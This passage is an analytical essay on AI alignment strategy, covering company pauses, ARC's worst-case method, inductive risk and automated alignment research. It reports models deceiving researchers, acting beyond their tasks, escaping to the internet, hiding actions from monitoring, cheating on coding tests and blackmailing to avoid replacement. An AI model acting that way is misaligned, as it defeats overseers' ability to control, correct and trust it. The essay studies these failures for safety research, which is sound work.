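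OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, although it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety overview describes the model as significantly safer than its predecessor in high-risk situations, and the company restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. A critic of the halt assumption can say that OpenAI saw a severe danger and deployed anyway. Dai can say that OpenAI deployed because its safety researchers had made the danger look manageable, as he predicts. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether OpenAI would have released the model without the safeguards.

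Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had blocked internet access, set teams of agents to try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI resumed training based on its own judgment that the problems looked solved.

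The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development.

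This fits Dai's account well. Leaders saw a problem, held back a launch, and soon afterwards launched a model that could do more to speed up AI research. But neither article reports test results showing that GPT-6.2 stays within its authorised scope, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem, made it look fixed, or decided to tolerate some of it. Each possibility would have different implications for the halt assumption.

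Anthropic's longest delay was earlier and got less attention. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, the company began a long delay in the same month that it dropped its pledge. The delay is consistent with the new policy, which still allows a pause when Anthropic is well ahead. This suggests that leaders may stop for a visible problem when they are well ahead and carry on when a rival is close behind. That would make p depend on the state of the race as much as on the problem, though this is one case and Anthropic is the only source for it.

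### How far the record goes

These episodes are evidence against the strongest scepticism, because leaders gave up time, and probably money, over problems they could see. But the longest of these stops lasted about four months, and most lasted weeks. A company's willingness to wait two weeks for a repair doesn't show that it would wait two years if the repair took that long. Dai's argument depends on how long leaders would have kept waiting if the safety researchers had failed. These episodes can't show that, because somebody always produced a fix that the company accepted.

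The stops also followed events that were more alarming than unsolved research problems usually are. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Nobody has tested whether leaders would stop for a theoretical argument, or for an undramatic problem like a poor model spec. The public also hears mostly about the problems for which companies stopped, and leaders may have noticed others and launched without disclosing them.

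Commercial motives make the behaviour harder to interpret. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. In November, when OpenAI was raising money and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, both companies stood to gain from a reputation for caution as well as from a new product.

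Two of the incidents also happened before any launch, which is a problem for Dai's account that one of his commenters had foreseen. A catastrophe could begin while a company is training or testing a model. Containment work then removes danger even if leaders would never have deployed an uncontained model, so it can have a large v at p = 1. The formula above and the argument it represents are therefore wrong for this kind of work.

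### Stopping without a named problem

Dai ends his list of problems by suggesting something that might work better than explaining each one. Decision-makers could come to realise that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, and that it is therefore very risky to base any decision only on the status of the visible ones. If leaders accepted this, solving a visible problem would no longer lead them to launch, and the objection to solving it would disappear.

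Anthropic's latest delay looks at first like a step in that direction. Amodei, who had called for slower progress in September, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety rather than to any specific incident. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

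Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from this, because only Anthropic knows the original date and Anthropic will decide when the work is finished. Anthropic had also released new versions of its top models on 9 November. The newsletter accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

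According to the prospectus, the reason was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is also using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment. The leaders could already see these problems. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Six weeks would be far too short for what Dai proposes. He thinks people should stop first, look patiently for the considerations they have missed, and attempt the transition to advanced AI only when they seem to have found the most important ones.

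## Worst-case theory or experiments on current models

Before anyone builds a proposed alignment method, some researchers look for any believable story in which it would fail, however capable the system becomes. Others think that such reasoning soon becomes unrealistic, and that people learn more by testing methods on current models and fixing what goes wrong. The two sides disagree partly about a factual question, whether the failures of today's models resemble those of later ones, and partly about how much evidence to demand before relying on a method.

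### Rejecting an algorithm on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research group headed by Paul Christiano, works mainly on theory. ARC rejects an algorithm as soon as anyone there can tell a believable story in which it eventually fails. This lets its researchers rule out most algorithms without building them.

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video should get the highest rating. This algorithm could fail if the network comes to understand the world better than the raters do. The AI could then find a plan that takes control of the cameras and shows fake footage. If the raters would score that footage higher than accurate footage of any outcome, the AI would choose that plan. Researchers don't have to show that this failure is likely.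 If it is consistent with everything they know about the world, they drop the algorithm and look for another.

An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they would miss. This fails in a different story, where the network found its model of the world through a search too large for any assistant to retrace, so the assistants can't say what is happening outside the cameras' view. A story also has to be possible. In one, the AI simulated the world at the level of atoms, including the computer it was running on, which can't be done. The researcher had to find a version without that flaw before counting the story against the algorithm.

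ARC acknowledges that it may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models. Under its rule, ARC would reject a method that fails only on a network nobody would ever train. This means ARC accepts few bad algorithms, though it probably rejects some good ones too.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that ARC now wants to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere, and then train it to avoid the bad behaviour predicted. Ordinary training rewards or penalises only what a model does in training, so it can't distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only while it believes someone is training it. Christiano hopes that an explanation of how the model reaches its answers could distinguish them.

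He has a fairly exact test for an explanation. An explanation of a chess program should let researchers estimate how often it will beat another program from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. Unlike in the ambitious interpretability discussed earlier, no person has to be able to read the explanation. Anyone can compare the estimate with what the network does, so ARC's theorists also depend on experiments. ARC can't yet pass this kind of test even for the simplest networks. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months.

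Christiano guesses that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If all of that reduction came from the 10% chance of full success, full success would have to lower the risk by about 4 percentage points. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought that a compact explanation of how an AI does something would help people build AIs that do it more efficiently (capability spillover). Another argued that even a complete explanation would not identify which behaviour people want, since the same act can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another. Christiano would use the explanation to answer narrower questions, such as how likely an investigator is to find something horribly wrong. He admits that a model could arrange for investigators to find nothing, and that dealing with this will take philosophical work ARC has not finished.

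### Learning from the models that exist

People who prefer experiments often cite technologies that came before the theory explaining them. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved it half a century later, but a theory of why such engines work and what limits them began to emerge only in the early 19th century. Steelmakers likewise used the Bessemer process long before anyone could fully explain it. Theory without data tends to go wrong because nothing corrects its mistakes. If each step of an argument is 90% likely to be sound, a ten-step argument has a 35% chance of being sound throughout, and a twenty-step argument has a 12% chance.

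This is a good reason to distrust a long argument that some algorithm is safe. It counts for less against ARC's rejections, which need only one sound story each. The historical pattern also has exceptions. Physicists, for example, had most of the relevant theory before they built nuclear weapons. A fifty-year wait for the theory did engineers little harm with steam, but it could be fatal with AI. People who make the historical argument usually know this, so they want researchers to produce evidence early by deliberately creating deception and similar faults in models too weak to be dangerous.

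Evidence from recent models is more direct. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he was getting nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests, lying and blackmailing people to avoid replacement. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says has not held up. Anthropic measures alignment with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. The remedies were simple. Anthropic added some example answers, training prompts and data for the reward model to stop models from doing things like blackmail when acting on their own, and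 the measured rate fell to about zero.

When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested, its misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Leike still thinks that test recognition explains only a small part of the progress. Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more aware of tests, and the resulting model was less aware of them and less misaligned. If test recognition explained most of the progress, misbehaviour should have gone up. This is fairly good evidence, although it comes from one company, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

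His essay appeared before the hacking incidents of summer 2026. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought these incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, even though the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If so, the audits may be measuring something that matters little once a model has real tools and a hard task. But the commenter offered this only as an impression, and the number of known incidents also depends on how many agents each company ran and how carefully it looked for them.

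### What carries over to later models

Leike agrees that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He is optimistic anyway, because he thinks models will change gradually enough for safeguards to change with them, and because he hopes AI systems will take over much of the research.

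Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, has seen much of the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models pretty well aligned but argues that researchers have met only the easy versions of the problems. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce a model with bad aims, and had given each a probability of being catastrophic:

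- General training on text might do it without any help. He gave this 5–10% and has since lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models have continued to act as predictors of text, without aims of their own.
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15%). This has happened, but the characters were easy to catch, often because they wrote down their plans.
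- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward a model for gathering money and influence (20–25%). He thinks companies have done too little of this training for anyone to know.

The first estimate shows that current models can change a forecast about later ones. The second is harder to interpret because people know only about the failures they have found, which would be easy to detect whether or not there were also hidden ones. Hubinger expects better-hidden failures for a separate reason. A weak model is bad at imitating a cunning superintelligence, so training favours cruder characters. More capable models can play the cunning character well, and training may start to favour it.

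Christiano thinks today's failures generalize fairly well to future models. He sees nothing conceptually new in the step from a model that hacks into Hugging Face to get reward to one that tries to take over the US government. But he doesn't conclude that researchers will find the remedy by observing more such failures. He argues that the failure is already familiar and that researchers could do much of the thinking about new remedies now.

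Two models can fail in the same way without the same remedy working on both. A penalty for hacking may stop a model that can't conceal its hacking but teach concealment to one that can, even if hacking earns both the same reward. Christiano worries that very capable models may all end up doing whatever training is likely to reward, however developers adjust the details of training. Methods that rely on adjusting those details would then all fail. ARC wants a method that works even in that case, while most experimental work relies on the details making a difference.

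Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. By "break down" he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods could work in principle but developers might still apply them badly, and he considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (*Paul Christiano*, interview, Patel 2026). The two estimates can both be right. If three approaches each had a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be 12.5% if their failures were independent and 50% if they always failed together. Christiano expects failures to be strongly correlated, so adding more experimental methods of the same kind may protect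 people less than it seems to.

Researchers can check part of this one generation at a time. They could settle on a method using today's model, predict how well it will work on the next one, and then apply it unchanged. Repeated success would be evidence for Leike's gradual picture. Hubinger also wants more "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a fault, so that researchers know what a good method should find. Neither kind of experiment tests the first model capable of preventing people from correcting it, so whether the evidence carries over to that model is a strategic estimate.

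### How bad each error would be

Even if everyone agreed about what carries over, they would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, which is the problem of inductive risk. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses on evidence that is never conclusive, so they have to judge when it is strong enough. The more serious a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. People should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but weaker evidence would do for accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

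An invented example shows what it means for AI. A company wants to let an AI agent change its software without a person reviewing each change. The danger is that a change will expose a customer's private messages, and the company has a safety method that should prevent this. It tests the method in 1,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

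(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

Two managers accept this bound of 0.3%, or at most three leaks in every 1,000 changes. Reviewing 1,000 changes would take 1,000 hours and catch every leak. The first manager would spend up to 100 hours of staff time to prevent one leak, so preventing three is worth 300 hours to her. She relies on the method and drops the review. The second would spend up to 10,000 hours per leak, so the review is worth 30,000 hours to him and he keeps it. Both managers read the test correctly, but they place different values on preventing a leak. The second would drop the review only if the leak rate were below 1 in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

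Now suppose the company is about to switch to a more capable model. Both managers think there is a 90% chance that the test result carries over, and that otherwise half of all changes will leak something. The rate to plan for is then

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.3%

At 53 leaks per 1,000 changes (5.3%), the first manager also wants the review, because preventing those leaks is worth 5,300 hours to her. A million successful trials on the old model would lower the estimate only to 5.0%. Her crux is now whether the old model's result carries over, and she would have to be nearly 99% sure that it does to drop the review. This isn't a crux for the second manager, because even if he were certain that the result carried over, his estimate would still be the original 0.3%, which he already found too high.

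Values can also affect the test itself. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, used studies of the toxic chemical dioxin to argue that the consequences of error also matter during research, when scientists choose a method, classify data and interpret results. In the software example, the agent might have copied a customer's first name into a log that only staff can read. If the testers count this as a leak, they have one failure in 1,000 and the upper bound rises to about 0.47%. Testers who worry more about missed leaks than false alarms will count more borderline cases as leaks.

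Critics of Rudner answered that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, as the testers did for the two managers. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that Rudner's argument was open to criticism but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, because in practice advisers have to put their results in a form others can use. A safety team that has to rate a model "High" or "Critical" is in that position, because someone has to choose the cutoff. The team can still publish its counts and borderline cases alongside the rating, so that people with other standards can apply their own cutoff.

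### A way of searching, or a standard of proof?

ARC's rule lets one plausible story outweigh any number of successful tests, which looks like an extreme standard of proof. Its defenders can reply that the rule is a way of searching for methods and implies no particular attitude to risk. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who now sits on ARC's board, set out the basis for this reply in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). When cryptographers design a way to send secret messages, they assume that an eavesdropper reads everything. They don't believe this is usually true, but they assume it because a solution to the hard case also covers the easier ones. A commenter on the post added that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one.

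Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits in the post, suggested asking separately when people should *believe* that things will go badly and when they should *focus* on the cases where they do. Christiano's position makes sense given this distinction. He works on a case he considers 20–30% likely, calls ARC's approach a backup plan, and thinks most alignment work should go into building scientific understanding. Someone with a high tolerance for risk could make the same choice, so the reply succeeds against the objection that ARC's method reflects excessive caution.

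ARC's rejection of a method doesn't justify telling a developer that the method is too dangerous to use. Shlegeris explains that a misaligned AI looking for a gap in its safeguards will probably find one if it is capable enough, so the existence of a gap is a good reason to expect disaster. But the training process isn't aimed at producing a hostile model, so if hostile models are among the possible results, the risk depends on how common they are. Under its rule, ARC would reject a training method that produces one hostile model in a million just as it would reject one that produces them half the time, though a developer should care a great deal about the difference.

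The search strategy also has to be a better use of researchers' time than the alternatives, which depends on whether a method that survives every plausible story of failure exists and whether anyone can find it in time. Cryptographers can state exactly what their eavesdropper is able to do, but ARC has to judge which stories are plausible. A researcher who is more afraid of overlooking a failure will accept more stories as plausible than one who is more afraid of discarding a good idea, so even the search depends partly on attitudes to error. The stakes are much lower than in a decision to deploy, because if ARC wrongly rejects an idea, somebody else can still test it.

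## Handing alignment research to AI systems

Researchers on both sides of the argument over theory and experiment, including Leike and Christiano, expect AI systems to take on alignment research. Some want to bring this about sooner, so that alignment research speeds up when AI starts to speed up AI development. In 2026 several groups tested parts of this proposal, and their results depended heavily on whether the task came with a score.

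### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith made the fullest case for handing alignment research to AI systems. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can safely rely on helps them get better at handling the next, more capable AI. He is most afraid that the capabilities loop will take off while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few. People would then run out of time unless the alignment problem turned out to need little work or somebody held capabilities back.

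His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build this weaker system, so he thinks that aiming for it first loses nothing. It may also make success possible if people can align a very good AI researcher but can't work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. People could still review the research and step in when they found a problem.

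Carlsmith thinks the plan could fail on any of three conditions:

- **Evaluation.** People have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, including research that no experiment or proof can check.
- **Scheming.** The AI systems must not be secretly working against people, or people must be able to get safe and excellent work out of them anyway.
- **Resources.** Somebody has to provide enough time, data, computing power, staff and attention from company leaders.

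He thinks current models are quite unlikely to be scheming. If powerful AI comes soon, the first systems able to do top-level research may be fairly similar to current models, and so may not scheme either. Short timelines therefore make the second condition easier to meet but the third much harder.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In the kind that is easiest to judge, which he calls "number-go-up", people check whether a measurement improved. In normal science they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but new data and mathematics keep correcting their answers. In conceptual research they don't have new data or mathematics to correct them when they need a verdict, so they can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy and predicting the future, where people have a much weaker record of reaching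 agreement.

Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is number-go-up. Finding out why training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave elsewhere is normal science. Deciding which future failures to worry about is largely conceptual, and so is combining many results into a judgment that a model is safe. The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how hard the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions.

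Wei Dai objected that capabilities research may be easier to automate because its results are easier to check. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue, or later by the world's output of chips and electricity, while evaluating alignment research depends on human judgment that may be faulty. They can also recover from a failed capabilities project and try again. If capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, work on automating alignment will not change that. Dai expects the least worried people to push ahead fastest, and thinks only laws or social norms could stop them. Carlsmith basically agreed, and said it was very possible that Dai was right about automation.

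*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the objection more precise by comparing how each kind of work can be tested. Developers who want an AI that makes money can score it on an imaginary investment portfolio, then on a real one, then on the value of a company it helps to run. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but a reckless company could repeat even the last one a few times. An equally direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safe tests, such as whether human reviewers like a piece of alignment research, may not measure what matters. According to the note, a core crux is whether any alignment tasks have feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

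In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the same institute argue that automating alignment research could fail disastrously even if no AI system is scheming. They imagine each generation of AI helping people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the new generation, which then helps assess its successor. They worry that one of these estimates will be convincing but wrong. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes so unlike human ones that reviewers don't think to look for them.

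Studies that are each correct can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is safe, then run five studies, each four times as likely to give a reassuring result if the model is safe than if it isn't. All five results are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the remaining risk is about 0.1%. If all five depend on the same assumption, such as that the model can't recognise tests, and the later four add nothing to the first, the odds are only 4 to 1 and the risk is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-run studies to share more assumptions than human ones, because copies of the same model would design them.

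Supporters' best reply is that checkable research can make the rest easier to check. Carlsmith would use large amounts of automated experimental work to improve how people evaluate AI research. For example, researchers could keep a recent string theory result out of a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the model to reproduce it. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without any major conceptual advance that they can't test. *Takes on Automating Alignment* recommends that researchers start by converting alignment tasks into a form in which an agent can raise a score step by step.

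That conversion requires someone to judge that the score tracks alignment. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay also pointed out that when an AI reviews a paper, people can usually check its claim that an important idea is missing, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the kind of alignment work that is easiest to check. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten known failures in small open models, one failure at a time. The failures included deception, flattery, bias and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, the automated researchers were given three to five safety benchmarks on which to improve the models' scores.

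Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, with the other agents' results to learn from. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using benchmark data. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

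share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half the possible improvement. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven results. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the score zero. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

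The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

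Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without trying them out. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the top score favours methods that got lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had very little to beat. A fairer test would let people run experiments for as long as the agents did.

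Chen and colleagues instead think the result supports a division of labour where people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods in bulk, and people refine those methods. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help, in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. But all the agents had read the published research, and on flattery 98% of their methods built on the approach of one earlier paper. The agents didn't need a person to set their direction partly because other people had already published good directions.

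Later work suggests that people are still needed to create benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026) found that people directing research agents to create benchmarks still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at locating "hacks", where a system has gained its score by exploiting a loophole. *ReSI* (2026) proposes a system that repeatedly looks for a model's weaknesses and trains against them, accepting each update only if it passes a fixed set of conditions. Such a system can make steady progress on what the conditions measure, but it cannot detect failures they don't cover.

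Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of Carlsmith's safety loop, in which a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's result is impressive for 60 hours, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise the same score that Anthropic used to judge the result.

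### Two questions without one

Much research has no numerical score for agents to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper, on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, is close to alignment research. The other is about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. The agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

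The agents surveyed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

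The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents needed to start again but added caveats instead. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters, because developers could train agents on the verdicts of an AI that recognises bad research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

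The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, except that this agent spent all its money in just over two days. Of the 11 collaborators who gave predictions in advance, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, so the agents did better on the engineering than most of these collaborators expected.

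Since both experiments used Opus 4.8, the contrast suggests that having a score made a large difference. But the experiments also differed in the number of agents, the software around them and the task, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A laboratory could run one by giving agents the same question with and without a benchmark that measures progress, then having experts grade the papers without knowing which agents had the benchmark.

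The two rejected papers were normal science, the kind of research Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about. The agents failed at doing the research, but the authors easily saw what was wrong with it. Carlsmith can reply that his plan is to wait for AI that can match the best human experts, which Opus 4.8 evidently can't. Neither experiment included the conceptual work that most worries Dai and Bowkis.

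### When both kinds of research speed up

The experiments should raise anyone's estimate of how much checkable alignment work AI can do. Whether this is enough depends on how much AI speeds up everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at human speed alignment needs ten more years of research and dangerous AI is 20 years away. AI then makes checkable research ten times faster and leaves the rest at human speed. If a share c of the work is checkable, the fraction of the original time it takes is

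(1 − c) + c/10

Now suppose that 70% of alignment research and 95% of capabilities research is checkable:

- Alignment takes 10 × (0.30 + 0.07) = 3.7 years.
- Dangerous AI arrives in 20 × (0.05 + 0.095) = 2.9 years.

Without AI, alignment research would have finished ten years early. With AI it finishes too late, even though it goes almost three times as fast. If Carlsmith's methods raised the share of alignment work that can be checked to 90%, the research would take only 1.9 years and finish in time. For someone who accepts the other figures, whether alignment finishes in time depends on that share. Chen's results can't be used to estimate it, because the team chose failures that already had benchmarks.

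Dai's objection is a reason to slow capabilities down, and he uses it that way. It is sometimes taken as a reason not to automate alignment research, but the example doesn't support that. If alignment researchers refused to use AI, they would need the full ten years, and dangerous AI would still arrive in 2.9 years.

The case for automating alignment research would change if doing so brought dangerous AI much closer. An agent that can devise training methods to reduce deception could probably also devise methods to raise mathematics scores if someone swapped the benchmarks. Carlsmith replies, much as Christiano did about RLHF, that safety researchers can add little to capabilities. He also says they can concentrate on using AI labour well once it exists, without trying to make it available sooner. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't require estimating how much anyone contributes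 to capabilities progress. In any case, companies and researchers have already built similar agents for capabilities work, and Kirgis and colleagues list several.

Supporters can also point out that poor checking slows capabilities research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that when developers train research and coding agents, the limit is more often verifying what the agents did than the agents' raw ability. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve this, and alignment researchers could use the solutions. Carlsmith admits that this is only partly reassuring. A mistake in capabilities research may waste a training run, whereas a mistake in a safety assessment may be impossible to undo. Chen and colleagues worry that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A researcher can fit dozens of half-hour trials into 48 hours, but not even one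 three-day trial, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities even where both are checkable.

### Who gets the labour

A good automated researcher helps only if somebody assigns it to alignment. The last example assumed that alignment gets enough computing power to make its checkable work ten times faster. If companies provide only enough to make it three times faster, then even with 90% of the work checkable, alignment takes 10 × (0.10 + 0.30) = 4 years and is again too late. Carlsmith considers such shortages extremely serious and offers no answer except that people have to invest the resources and make the time.

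The most persuasive answer is that the work is cheap enough that a company could pay for a lot of alignment research without giving up much. An automated researcher in Chen's experiment cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid people. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, while one published training process used around 300,000 pairs of answers. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

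But the same fall in price makes capabilities research cheaper, and a company will compare what each use of its chips brings in. It has good commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice, such as a model obeying instructions hidden in a web page, but less reason to pay for months of work on a failure that hasn't yet appeared in any product. Experiments can show how much an automated result costs, but not how many a company will fund when a rival is close behind. Outsiders could learn something about this if companies published the share of their computing power that goes to alignment.

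### What else the time could buy

People who build automated researchers have less time to do alignment research themselves, and Carlsmith warns that some may start too early. Suppose a team could automate its safety tests with six months of work now, or with one month using a better model due in a year. Starting now takes five more months of work but delivers the automated tests seven months sooner. It is worthwhile only if the tests are useful enough in those seven months to justify the extra work.

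*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that automating this work should already be a priority. It distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including the choice of ideas. The case for starting now is much stronger for processes designed by people, given how the agents in the NeurIPS experiment handled their own ideas.

David Africa, who graded one of those papers, thinks the field should stop funding people mainly to implement ideas. He expects senior researchers with good judgment to become much more valuable as experiments become easier to carry out. The rejected papers support his view, since the agents were good at implementation and bad at judgment. However, researchers usually develop judgment by running experiments themselves, so a field that followed his advice might have too few senior people in ten years. That shortage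 would matter less to someone who expects dangerous AI in three years.

Carlsmith also considers ways the world might do without automated alignment research. The alignment problem might be easy, or dangerous AI might be a long way off. Governments might agree on a long pause, or AI might help scientists copy human minds into computers, where those minds could work faster. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these. He also thinks extra time would be extremely valuable even if automation succeeds, because it is dangerous to do a huge amount of alignment research in a hurry while capabilities are growing very fast.

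Critics say that automation distracts people from holding capabilities back. Carlsmith replies that it isn't a distraction, because it deserves at least a substantial part of the effort. This doesn't answer the critics, who dispute how much effort it deserves. In the example, automation would still need about ten months of delay to be in time if 70% of alignment research is checkable, and three and a half years if only 40% is. Someone who believes the 40% figure has good reason to spend most of their effort on getting the delay.

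## More alignment research or more time: how much risk is acceptable?

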